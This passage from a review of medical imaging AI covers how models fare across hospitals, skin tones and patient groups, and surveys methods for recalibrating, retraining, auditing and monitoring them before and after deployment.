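| Yale, pictures only | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| Yale, with the referring doctor's note | 38.9% | 28.8% |

This comes closer to testing population shift, because the same models did the same task on different collections of patients. But severe disease made up 44% of the Yale cases and under 20% of the public ones. The hospital photographs were also messier, and the models may have seen the public ones in training. Any of these differences could have caused the drop, and the main results are not broken down by skin tone.

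The referring doctor's note helped on average but also turned many right answers wrong. When the note only described the patient, it corrected 21.5% of GPT-4.1's wrong answers and overturned 32.8% of its right ones. When the note suggested a diagnosis, it corrected 37.5% and overturned 23.0%. The paper's discussion presents the overturned answers as shares of all cases, but its accuracy figures add up only if they are shares of the originally right answers. Misleading suggestions can't fully explain the overturned answers, since notes without a suggestion overturned at least as many. Some of those answers might have changed anyway if the researchers had repeated the question without the note.

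*IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested models newer than GPT-4.1, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, in 1,240 conversations with simulated patients. The skin photographs came from the DDI collection. Two chat models graded the conversations from 1 to 5, using instructions the researchers had adjusted to bring the models' grades in line with doctors' grades. Claude Opus 4.6 came first overall with 3.61, although it was also one of the two graders.

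The models' advice was less safe when the patient had cancer, scoring 3.24 compared with 3.51 for harmless conditions. They described cancers about as well as harmless lesions, but often told patients to see a doctor only if the problem didn't improve. In a separate test of four models, removing the photograph but keeping the patient's description of the lesion lowered the average safety score by just 0.18 points. The researchers drew their images from a pool with good coverage of all skin tones, so they could have compared safety on light and dark skin, but their main results don't include this comparison.

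### Tests of skin tone

The few results by skin tone come mostly from older models and small samples. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested ChatGPT and three skin apps. ChatGPT named the right condition in 10 of 34 pictures of the lightest skin and 6 of 34 of the darkest. The 95% interval for this gap is about −8 to 32 points, so the test can't show whether ChatGPT is worse on dark skin. Its accuracy was low even on the lightest skin, where it was wrong about 70% of the time.

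A test of GPT-4o by Patel Housley and colleagues found a clearer gap. The review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports that the model's accuracy at detecting melanoma was 71% on Fitzpatrick types I and II and 42% on types V and VI. That difference is too large to be chance, though a different mix of other lesions in the two groups could explain part of it. The review also gives sensitivities of 100% for the lightest group and 43% for the darkest, but these are much less reliable because they seem to rest on very few melanomas. Their confidence intervals are consistent with the model detecting 5 of 5 in the lightest group and 3 of 7 in the darkest.

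Nijjer, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases*, tried to limit the effect of the disease mix by choosing conditions evenly represented across skin tones. They tested SkinGPT-4, a chat model built for dermatology, on 300 cases and found a 10-point gap in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin. If the cases were evenly spread across skin types, each type had only about 50, so the gap could also be due to chance. The paper's abstract and results are also inconsistent about how fair the researchers' own adapted models were.

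A model designed to be fair can still perform poorly for some groups. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that its model was 41.4% accurate on the Fitzpatrick17k skin type where it did worst, and presents this as a success.

Some tests leave out dark skin altogether. *Beyond the Surface* tested GPT-4 on 200 close-up images of moles and melanomas, none from patients with skin types V or VI. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* describes itself as the first systematic test of that model on melanoma across skin tones, and notes that small samples had limited earlier attempts.

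### Changing only the stated race or sex

In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) at Osaka Metropolitan University took 286 cases published in the journal *Radiology* and wrote eight versions of each. The images stayed the same, and only the description of the patient as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White, and male or female, changed. The researchers gave the versions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study can't test population shift, because all eight versions of a case use images of the same patient.

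The paper's results are weak evidence for its conclusions that the models are biased and that asking them to think step by step may help. The researchers made 288 comparisons, 216 between races and 72 between sexes, and 14 were statistically significant at the 5% level. If race and sex had no effect, chance alone would produce about 14 significant results (0.05 × 288). The researchers chose not to correct for multiple comparisons, so as not to miss a real difference.

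Chance would produce about five significant results for each prompt, whereas the basic prompt produced ten and step-by-step prompting produced none. This difference could be due to chance, because the comparisons reuse the same answers and one unlucky set can produce several significant results. The largest difference among GPT-5's scores on images, across all versions and prompts, was about 3 points. A small bias could still exist, and a better test would fix a few comparisons in advance and repeat them on new cases.

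### Better models, few results by group

The models have improved quickly. In an earlier study, GPT-4 named the right diagnosis from the history and images in 15% of the *Radiology* cases, while GPT-5 did so in about 50%. Radiologists in an earlier study scored 48%. Horiuchi and colleagues warn that the cases were online before the models' training ended, so GPT-5 may have seen some of the answers. GPT-5 scored about 81% when given a written description of the findings instead of the images, which suggests that it had more trouble detecting abnormalities than interpreting them.

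*Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar improvement on questions about mammograms, where GPT-5 scored 10 to 40 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-5 was still right only 52% to 64% of the time, while models built for mammography exceeded 80%. On brain scans, GPT-5 averaged 44%.

The flagship models of late 2026 are newer than any in these tests, so they may no longer make some of these mistakes. Researchers already have some of the data needed to check whether any improvement reaches every group. EMBED, one of the mammogram collections that Florea and colleagues used, has similar numbers of Black and White women, and DDI is similarly balanced between light and dark skin. Researchers could test each new model on these collections, with and without the pictures, and publish its accuracy for each group.

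## Repairing a medical model for a new population

A hospital that finds a performance gap can correct the model's scores, retrain the model, or let it pass difficult cases to a doctor. The right repair depends on which kind of shift caused the gap and what the hospital can change. Many hospitals buy a model they cannot modify and control only what they do with its output.

| What changed | Repair to try first | What it needs |
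|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Correct the probabilities | An estimate of local prevalence |
| Scanner, camera or settings | Reset the threshold, and fine-tune if that isn't enough | Labelled local images from each machine |
| How the disease looks | Fine-tune on local images | Labelled local images and access to the model's internals |
| Who is pictured | Add images of the missing patients, or train for the worst-off group | The original training data, with each patient's group recorded |
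| How doctors label images | Relabel | Both sites' labelling rules, and doctors to apply one of them |

### Correcting for a changed prevalence

Prevalence shift is the cheapest to repair. The hospital multiplies the model's probability for each category by the ratio of how common the category is locally to how common it was in training, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P_T(k ∣ x) = r_k · P_S(k ∣ x) / Σⱼ r_j · P_S(j ∣ x), where r_k = P_T(k) / P_S(k)

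Suppose 90% of a model's training photographs show eczema and 10% show scabies, and the model gives a new photograph a 70% chance of eczema and a 30% chance of scabies. To adjust these for a clinic where the two are equally common, multiply each probability by the condition's share of cases in the clinic divided by its share of the training photographs. That ratio is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for eczema and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for scabies. The products are 0.39 and 1.5, which rescale to 21% and 79%, so scabies is now the more likely diagnosis.

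The correction assumes that each disease looks the same in both places and that the model was well calibrated to begin with, which neural networks often aren't. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) therefore repair the calibration at the same time. They replace the model's raw scores s with s/t + b, where t makes the model more or less confident and b contains one adjustment per category. They choose t and b using old labelled images, and multiply each image's error by r_k for its category.

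On 24 medical tasks with two categories each, this cut wrong decisions by an average of 25%, and it still worked when the prevalence estimate was slightly off. Godau and colleagues created the shifts by resampling images from the same collections, so they didn't test the method at a new site. The method is rarely used. Of 53 papers that used the same collections, only one mentioned recalibration.

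A hospital can take its prevalence estimate from medical records or surveys. It can also work backwards from the share f of patients that the model flags:

prevalence = (f − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If sensitivity is 80%, specificity is 90% and the model flags 17% of patients, about 10% are ill. This calculation works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in the new population as in the old one. Another method starts with a guess at the share of patients who are ill, uses it to correct each patient's probability, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In simulations for *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), this estimate got worse as the model's calibration got worse, but it stayed much closer to the truth than making no correction.

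These methods can't detect that two hospitals use different categories. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a class of tumour that one set of labelling rules couldn't represent. None of the statistical procedures tested revealed the problem, which had to be corrected using the written documentation. Someone should therefore read both hospitals' labelling rules before adjusting any numbers.

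### Resetting the threshold

Once the probabilities are right, the best decision threshold depends only on how bad each error is. Flagging a patient with probability p of disease is worthwhile when p × cost of a miss exceeds (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm, which gives

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, at any prevalence. By contrast, Godau's group found that thresholds tuned on the original data didn't carry over to a population with a different prevalence.

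If the hospital doesn't trust the probabilities, it can choose the threshold from the scores of local patients, as tuberculosis programmes do. This requires many patients known to be ill, because a threshold that flags 46 out of 50 of them could have a true sensitivity from about 81% to 97%. Regulation can also slow the process, because some places don't allow fully automatic recalibration (*RAISE*, 2023).

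Moving the threshold can reduce missed disease only by increasing false alarms, or the reverse. If the model's AUROC is lower in the new population, it ranks ill patients above healthy ones less reliably than before and needs retraining.

### Fine-tuning on local images

To fine-tune a model, the hospital collects labelled local images, sets some patients aside for testing, and continues the original training on the rest in small steps. It can adjust the whole network or only the last layer. Adjusting only the last layer needs fewer images and worked well for household objects. In dermatology, adding clinic cases helped far more when researchers favoured conditions that the original data lacked. A broad skin model could learn something from ten examples per category.

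The main risk is that fine-tuning makes the model less accurate on images it used to handle well. A model fine-tuned on images from one hospital's scanner may get worse on images from another's, so the hospital should include some of the original training images in the fine-tuning if it can get them, and repeat the tests on every patient group it serves.

Users of multimodal chat models can put labelled examples in the prompt instead. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, gave Qwen2.5-VL eight examples, balanced between groups and diagnoses, with each eye scan it checked for glaucoma. The accuracy gap between groups, averaged over gender, race and ethnicity, fell from 9.9 to 5.8 points, and overall accuracy rose from 64.9% to 66.4%. But eight random examples reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so nearly all the reduction came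 from giving examples rather than from balancing them. The examples came from the same collection as the test scans, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work at another hospital.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group has little influence on the model. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a method from a 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the average error of whichever group is doing worst:

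min over θ of [ max over g of (1/n_g) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's internal numbers, n_g is the number of images from group g, the sum covers those images, and ℓ is the error on one image. Suppose one group supplies 90% of the images. Model A has an average error of 0.20 on this group and 0.60 on the other, while model B has 0.25 and 0.40. Ordinary training would select A because its overall average error is lower, at 0.24 against 0.265. Group DRO would select B because its error on its worst group is 0.40, against 0.60 for A.

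This method can backfire if a group's images are blurred or its labels are wrong. The model's error on that group will stay high whatever it learns, so training will keep concentrating on that group to the detriment of the others. The method also requires a record of every training patient's group, which many hospitals don't keep.

Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, do without demographic records by sorting images into clusters that look alike and treating each cluster as a group. They tested this on two collections of skin images and one of mammograms. With the best of several training methods, the average AUROC gap between demographic groups was 0.067 when they trained on clusters, compared with 0.082 when they trained on the demographic groups. The worst group's AUROC was also higher with clusters, at 0.869 compared with 0.851. But with another training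 method, clusters gave a larger gap, 0.106 compared with 0.095.

The paper proves that training on clusters protects every demographic group if each group consists of whole clusters. The proof doesn't apply to the paper's main skin collection, where all seven clusters contained both men and women. The test images came from the same collections as the training images.

Another approach gives each group its own path through the network. *DuetMoE* (Tian, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to outline the area that radiotherapy should target. A separate "router" for each hospital selects which parts of a shared network process its scans. This reduced the gap between hospitals by up to 30.7%, measured by how well the model's outlines overlapped with doctors' outlines. The test patients were new but came from the same three hospitals as the training patients. A fourth hospital would need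 a router trained on its own scans.

### Removing demographic information

As the chest X-ray studies showed, a model's features can reveal a patient's age, sex and race. A popular way to remove this information is adversarial training. One part of the network diagnoses disease from the features, another part tries to guess the patient's group from them, and training adjusts the features to minimise

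loss = diagnosis error − λ × group-guessing error

The minus sign rewards features that make the group hard to guess, and λ sets the strength of the reward.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether this makes models fairer and whether the improvement carries over to other hospitals. They used about 854,000 chest X-rays from six collections, gathered in Boston, Stanford, Bethesda (two collections), Alicante in Spain and Hanoi. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston images, one for every combination of four findings, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The methods included ordinary training, group DRO and two versions of adversarial training. They also ran parts of the analysis on one collection of skin images and one of eye images.

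The study used the same frozen-feature test as the earlier chest X-ray studies to measure how much each model's features revealed about a patient's group. Models whose features revealed more had larger gaps between groups in missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" by age, 0.71 for fluid around the lungs by race, and 0.59 for a collapsed lung by sex. This is stronger evidence that encoding group information causes the gaps than the earlier finding that features contain it, but it isn't proof, because the training methods differ in other ways that could affect both.

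On new images from Boston, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart missed the condition at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap with almost no loss of AUROC. But for "no finding", models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, so the same predicted probability was less likely to correspond to the same actual frequency in every group.

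A model's AUROC in Boston was a good guide to its AUROC at other hospitals, but its fairness in Boston was often a poor guide to its fairness elsewhere. The researchers calculated the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of finding and patient grouping. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age. For a collapsed lung with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three were between 0 and 0.5.

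A model that is fair where it was trained can become unfair elsewhere. One model trained at Stanford classified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points.

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing any data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight selection rules that use only data from the original hospital, after excluding models with a clearly lower AUROC. They judged each rule by how fair its chosen models were across 42 combinations of outside dataset, medical finding and patient grouping. Choosing models whose features revealed least about the patient's group led to smaller fairness gaps on the outside datasets, on average, than choosing models with the smallest gap on the original hospital's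 data. Among training methods, adversarial training did best.

The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ overstates how certain the advantage is, because a value that small probably comes from comparing random resamples, as in the CheXzero study. Of the five outside collections, only Stanford's records race, so the evidence on race comes from a single transfer of models from one American hospital to another. The rule is still a sensible default for a developer with no outside data, but a hospital with its own labelled images should compare the models on those instead.

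### Should a model use race and sex?

There is a simple mathematical argument against removing all demographic information. If the features carry no trace of a patient's group, the model must flag the same share of every group. Suppose 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones are ill, and the model flags 20% of each. At least 10% of its decisions must then be wrong in each group. In general, if π₀ and π₁ are the prevalences in two groups, and e₀ and e₁ are the error rates,

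e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) use this result to argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that removal can create new bias. They tested removal on Stanford X-rays after discarding half of the ill women to widen the difference in prevalence. They also tried a milder version that removes only what distinguishes men from women with the same diagnosis. The table shows their results for fluid in the lungs.

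| Training | AUROC for disease | AUROC for guessing sex | Gap in share flagged | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Sex removed | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Sex removed within each diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

These results only partly support the warning. Removal increased the gap in error rates in four of five tests on tables of data such as income and crime records, but halved it on the X-rays. On the X-rays, removal instead harmed calibration. The model's errors in estimating average risk for men and for women now differed by 10 percentage points. The milder version did better on both measures, but if one group's patients are more severely ill, it forces the model to treat mild and severe disease alike. No method removed all information about sex, and none of the tests used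 data from another hospital.

Jones, Glocker and their colleagues argue that the dispute has no single answer for all models, because the right repair depends on how the difference between groups arose. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives pairs of cases that would look the same in the data. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older patients because age raises the risk, so a model that reads brain scans should use age. Supplying the patient's age may even help if the scan doesn't reveal it. But skin cancer may appear more common in one racial group's biopsies only because the groups have different access to dermatologists. A model that learned this pattern would misjudge patients wherever access was more equal.

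The same ambiguity affects the appearance of disease and its labels. Breast cancer looks different in men and women for biological reasons, and a model should learn that difference. If software extracts labels from English reports more accurately than from Spanish ones, a model trained on those labels will be less accurate for Spanish-speaking hospitals, and only consistent relabelling is likely to help.

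Their test is to imagine the place where the model will be used and ask whether the difference between groups would still exist there. If it would, ordinary training is appropriate. If it wouldn't, the developer should rebalance the data or remove the group information if the difference is in prevalence, collect better images if it is in appearance, and relabel the images if it is in the labels.

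Later experiments partly contradict that advice. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) trained 660 models on X-rays, skin images and eye photographs. They introduced one kind of bias at a time into the training data and tested the models on unaltered images. Adversarial removal did little to correct bias in prevalence or labels. It helped the disadvantaged group when that group's training images were corrupted and the groups were easy to tell apart, but when the groups were hard to tell apart, it made the model worse for both, probably because it also destroyed signs of disease.

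They also proved that removing group information can't improve accuracy on exactly the kind of data the model was trained on. If the information improves predictions, removing it lowers accuracy, and if it doesn't, a well-trained model wouldn't have used it. The Boston results are compatible with this, because Yang's group measured gaps between patient groups instead of accuracy, and found the clearest case for removal at other hospitals, where the old patterns may no longer hold.

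Age and sex affect many diseases in much the same way everywhere, so a model can usually rely on them in a new population. Race is often linked to disease through income, housing or access to care, which differ from place to place. A developer should therefore require stronger evidence before letting a model rely on race, especially if hospitals in other countries will use the model.

### Closing a gap by making the better-off group worse

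Narrowing the gap between groups doesn't always help anyone. Suppose a model misses 10% of ill people in group A and 20% in group B, with 1,000 ill people in each. The developer could close the gap by ignoring a random ninth of the correct alarms in group A, so that the model misses 200 people in each group. This would satisfy a rule requiring equal sensitivity, but 100 more people in group A would go undiagnosed and nobody in group B would benefit.

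Discarding some of a model's alarms for the group it serves better can equalise error rates, but critics call this levelling down. Real training methods don't discard alarms so explicitly, but penalising the gap between groups can have a similar effect. Any change that shrinks the gap lowers the penalty, and worsening the better group's results is often easier than improving the worse group's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing equal error rates can make a model worse for every group.

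The usual objection is that equality in medicine matters because it helps people who are badly served, and levelling down helps none of them. When appointments are limited, fewer alarms in group A could free places for group B, but a clinic could share out its appointments more fairly without ignoring tumours it has detected.

A change that makes a model worse for the better-off group isn't levelling down if it helps the worse-off group. For example, if a model that missed 100 people in group A and 200 in group B were replaced by one that missed 130 and 150, group A would do worse, but the new model would miss 50 fewer people in group B and 20 fewer overall. Many people would accept that trade.

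### Adding synthetic images

Synthetic images could improve results for a neglected group without worsening them for other groups. In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, on skin images, chest X-rays and brain scans. They used rare combinations of disease and group more often in training, and had doctors choose which of two generated images better showed the disease. They then trained diagnostic models on both real and generated images.

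For chest X-rays, the AUROC for men rose from 0.71 to 0.74, close to the 0.76 that the original model had achieved for women, so at least part of the gain in fairness came from better performance for men. The paper's headline "fairness improvements" of 95.9% for skin, 80.0% for X-rays and 35.2% for brain scans are harder to interpret. They match the average percentage change in four different measures, one of which tripled for skin. On skin images, the gap in the share of cases correctly identified fell by 64%. On X-rays, the equivalent gap was already small and fell by only a fifth, and a simpler way of generating images did better.

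The researchers also tested on three other collections. Accuracy held up, but the fairness results were mixed, and the brain-scan task was to predict age group, not dementia. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* provides better evidence of a gain at outside sites. It reports that synthetic images raised one model's AUROC on outside data from 0.836 to 0.933.

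An image generator can recombine what is in its training images, but it can't reliably show how a disease looks on dark skin if those images include no such cases. In the *FairGen* study, experts asked which image better showed the disease chose a generated skin image over a real one in 85% of comparisons. This could mean the generated images are good or that they exaggerate textbook signs. A hospital should use synthetic images only for training and test only on real ones.

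### Letting the model abstain

Until a hospital has enough local images to repair a model, it can limit the model to the obvious cases. The model clears patients who score below a low threshold and flags those above a high one, and a doctor reviews everyone in between.

Conformal methods set such thresholds by ranking the scores of patients whose diagnosis is known. Suppose a hospital has 99 ill patients and wants the model to clear at most 5% of ill people. The hospital sets the low threshold at the fifth-lowest of their scores. The next ill patient's score is equally likely to take any of 100 positions in the ranking, and five of those are below the threshold, so the chance that the model clears this patient is 5%.

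This reasoning fails if the next patient comes from a different population, so the hospital has to use local patients. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a procedure that divides them into three sets. The first set corrects the scores for local prevalence by adding a constant b to the log-odds of each one:

log-odds of corrected score = log-odds of original score + b

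The hospital chooses b so that the average corrected score equals the share of patients who turned out to be ill. It uses the second set to choose the thresholds and the third to test them. All three sets need known outcomes, which can take years to arrive, so this method can check past cases but can't adjust the model as new patients come in.

A model can also meet a 5% limit for all ill people while wrongly clearing a much higher share of a small group. If 90% of ill people belong to group A and 10% to group B, a model that wrongly clears 4% of those in group A could wrongly clear 14% of those in group B and still meet the limit. The hospital should therefore check each group separately and, if necessary, refer more people from group B.

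Abstaining helps only if a doctor is available to read the images the model refers. If it refers 15% of 10,000 patients, a doctor has to read 1,500 images, many of them difficult. The Thai eye clinics needed specialists to review the photographs that Google's model rejected. A district without a radiologist would need to arrange similar reviews before it started using the model.

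## Approving a model for use and watching it afterwards

Before a hospital uses a model, whether bought or repaired, it needs to know how well the model works for each group of its patients. For most commercial products, nobody has published performance figures for each group.

### What a buyer can find out

Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 AI products on sale in Europe.

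Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, found 545 studies published between 2010 and November 2024 that tested 252 radiology products. The table shows how many studies described their patients by sex, age or race, and how many also gave the product's results for each group.

| Trait | Gave patient numbers by group | Also gave results by group |
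|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 of 453 | 59 |
| Age | 79 of 545 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 8 |
| Any of these | 392 of 545 | 77 |

The row for sex leaves out 92 studies of organs such as the breast and prostate, and one study can count in several rows. The 77 studies in the last row covered 52 products, so buyers of the other 200 would have found no usable results by group. Neither newer studies nor those funded by the manufacturer were significantly more likely to report such results.

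The review counts how often researchers reported results by group and does not compare the results themselves, so it can't show how large the gaps are. Walston and colleagues do calculate how bad a hidden gap could be:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of patients

The most studied product, Lunit Insight CXR, had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. Its sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 66%. That would require the software to catch every ill man, so 66% is a limit and not an estimate. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the limit is zero. (The formula also assumes that the disease is equally common in every group.)

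American buyers can also read the summaries that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes when it authorises a device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. Only 60 gave separate results for any group of patients, and 17 gave them by race or ethnicity. The share with separate results for any group rose from 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of those cleared later.

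Summaries from 2024 still left out a lot. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that, of 168 devices, 43.5% had summaries that gave the patients' sex, 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity, and only 29.2% gave both sensitivity and specificity. Manufacturers may have shown the FDA more than this, but hospitals can't check figures that were left out of the summaries.

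Registered trials add little evidence about how devices perform in different populations. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked only 34 of the devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered trial. Nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup, and 23 took place only in the United States. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they probably missed some that began after a device was cleared.

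In Japan, none of the approved products covered by *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* came with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three came with results by scanner manufacturer, which are useful because every hospital knows which scanners it owns. One lung nodule detector had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon ones, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers.

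### Which patients the data come from

Medical image collections come from a few places, mostly rich ones. The large X-ray collections from Boston and Stanford are American. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* notes that the eye images in UK Biobank come mainly from people of European descent. Almarie and colleagues cite a review of 555 brain-imaging models, most of which relied almost entirely on data from high-income regions.

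Even within the United States, the data are geographically concentrated. *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) examined 56 studies whose American patients could be traced to particular states. Forty used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states supplied no patients.

Researchers often don't describe the patients whose data they used. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* covers papers published in highly cited journals between 2020 and 2023, of which only 58.6% reported the patients' sex or gender and 35.8% their race, ethnicity or ancestry. A hospital in Ghana would usually have to ask the manufacturer whether a model was trained on any patients like its own.

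### Auditing a dataset for shortcuts

A developer can look for some problems in a dataset before training a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. It extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for medical images, to text and tables.

G-AUDIT gives two scores to every attribute in a dataset's records, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph. The first is utility, which measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

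utility = H(Y) − H(Y ∣ A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y, and H(Y ∣ A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute A. Suppose two clinics supply equal numbers of skin photographs, and cancer appears in 50% of one clinic's photographs and 10% of the other's. The uncertainty is 0.88 bits without knowing the clinic and 0.73 bits on average when the clinic is known. The clinic's utility is the difference, 0.15 bits. The tool also adjusts the score for chance.

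The second score is detectability, which measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The tool trains a network on most of the images, has it predict the attribute for the rest, and repeats this until every image has a prediction. A network could predict the clinic by detecting cancer, so when the disease causes what the image shows, the tool trains separate networks for images with and without cancer.

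An attribute that scores highly on both is a possible shortcut. These are some of the scores for ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of photograph | 0.052 | 0.86 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.89 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.11 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.17 |
| Fitzpatrick skin type | 0.000 | 0.42 |

An image's height in pixels can indicate which camera or clinic produced it, though it is unrelated to the skin shown. The network could still detect the original height after the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes how this could mislead a model. One clinic mainly saw patients at high risk of skin cancer, another saw general patients, and they used different cameras. One of the clinics also often put a ruler in the picture.

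To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial attribute to the images and varied how closely it matched the diagnosis. They then reversed the match in the test images. When the artificial attribute matched the diagnosis as closely as the riskiest real attributes do, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because a pattern is unlikely to reverse so completely in a real hospital.

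The zero for skin type means that skin type doesn't predict cancer in this collection. A model trained on the collection may still work less well on some skin types. A collection with no dark-skinned patients could also score zero, because an attribute that never varies can't predict anything, so the tool can't be relied on to reveal that a group is missing. It also needs a record of each attribute, and would flag the rulers only if someone had listed which photographs contained one. A clinician still has to judge the results, since some attributes with high scores, such as age, may be real risk factors.

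### From purchase to first use

A hospital should begin by writing down whom the model is for, in enough detail that staff can notice when a patient falls outside the description. For example, it could write "people aged 15 or over with a cough, X-rayed on one of our two machines before a nurse decides who needs a sputum test" rather than just "chest X-rays", which is too vague.

The next step is to compare these patients with the ones in the training and test data. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* suggests comparing the distribution of each feature, such as age, scanner and diagnosis. It also warns about unexpected links between features, such as a link between age and scanner.

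If the manufacturer gives results by group, the hospital can make a first estimate of its own sensitivity:

expected sensitivity = Σ (group's share of local ill patients × sensitivity in that group)

Suppose a product catches 92% of ill people under 60 and 80% of older ones. In a test where a fifth of the ill patients were older, its overall sensitivity would be 89.6%. In a hospital where three fifths of the ill patients are older, it would be 84.8%, even if the software worked exactly as the manufacturer reported. Differences in scanners or in the severity of disease could lower it further.

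The hospital should then run the model silently on the images of current patients, without showing its output to their doctors. Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, did this at a children's hospital in Toronto with a model that used ultrasound to detect blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the first silent run, no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the image format and the mix of left and right kidneys had all changed. After the team corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent runs.

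Withholding the model's results from clinicians creates an ethical problem if the model flags a tumour that the radiologist didn't report. The hospital could have a second radiologist review such cases within a few days, which would protect patients and also supply some of the missing diagnoses.

The pass criteria for each group should be set before anyone sees the results. One option is to require that the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity be above 80%. A group in which the model caught 56 of 60 ill patients would pass, with a lower end of 84%. A group in which it caught 19 of 20 would fail, with a lower end of 76%, although the measured sensitivity is higher. The hospital then needs test results from more patients in that group, and until it has them, doctors should read the group's images without the model.

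A silent run can't show how doctors will react to the model's advice, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that their reactions matter a great deal. The hospital should therefore start with one clinic, where doctors record their own reading before they see the model's. It can add clinics once it has compared the doctors' results with and without the model in each patient group.

### Monitoring when the diagnosis comes late

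A hospital can't promptly compare all of a screening model's outputs with patients' true diagnoses, because only flagged patients get follow-up tests soon and missed cancers may take years to appear. The hospital can quickly calculate what share of the alarms were right, but it can't calculate sensitivity because it doesn't know how many ill people the model cleared. It can test a random sample of cleared patients, as tuberculosis programmes can, and check a cancer registry for the rest once a year. Until those results arrive, it has to rely on indirect signals.

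| Signal | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | New scanner, software or mix of patients | Lower sensitivity to a rare disease |
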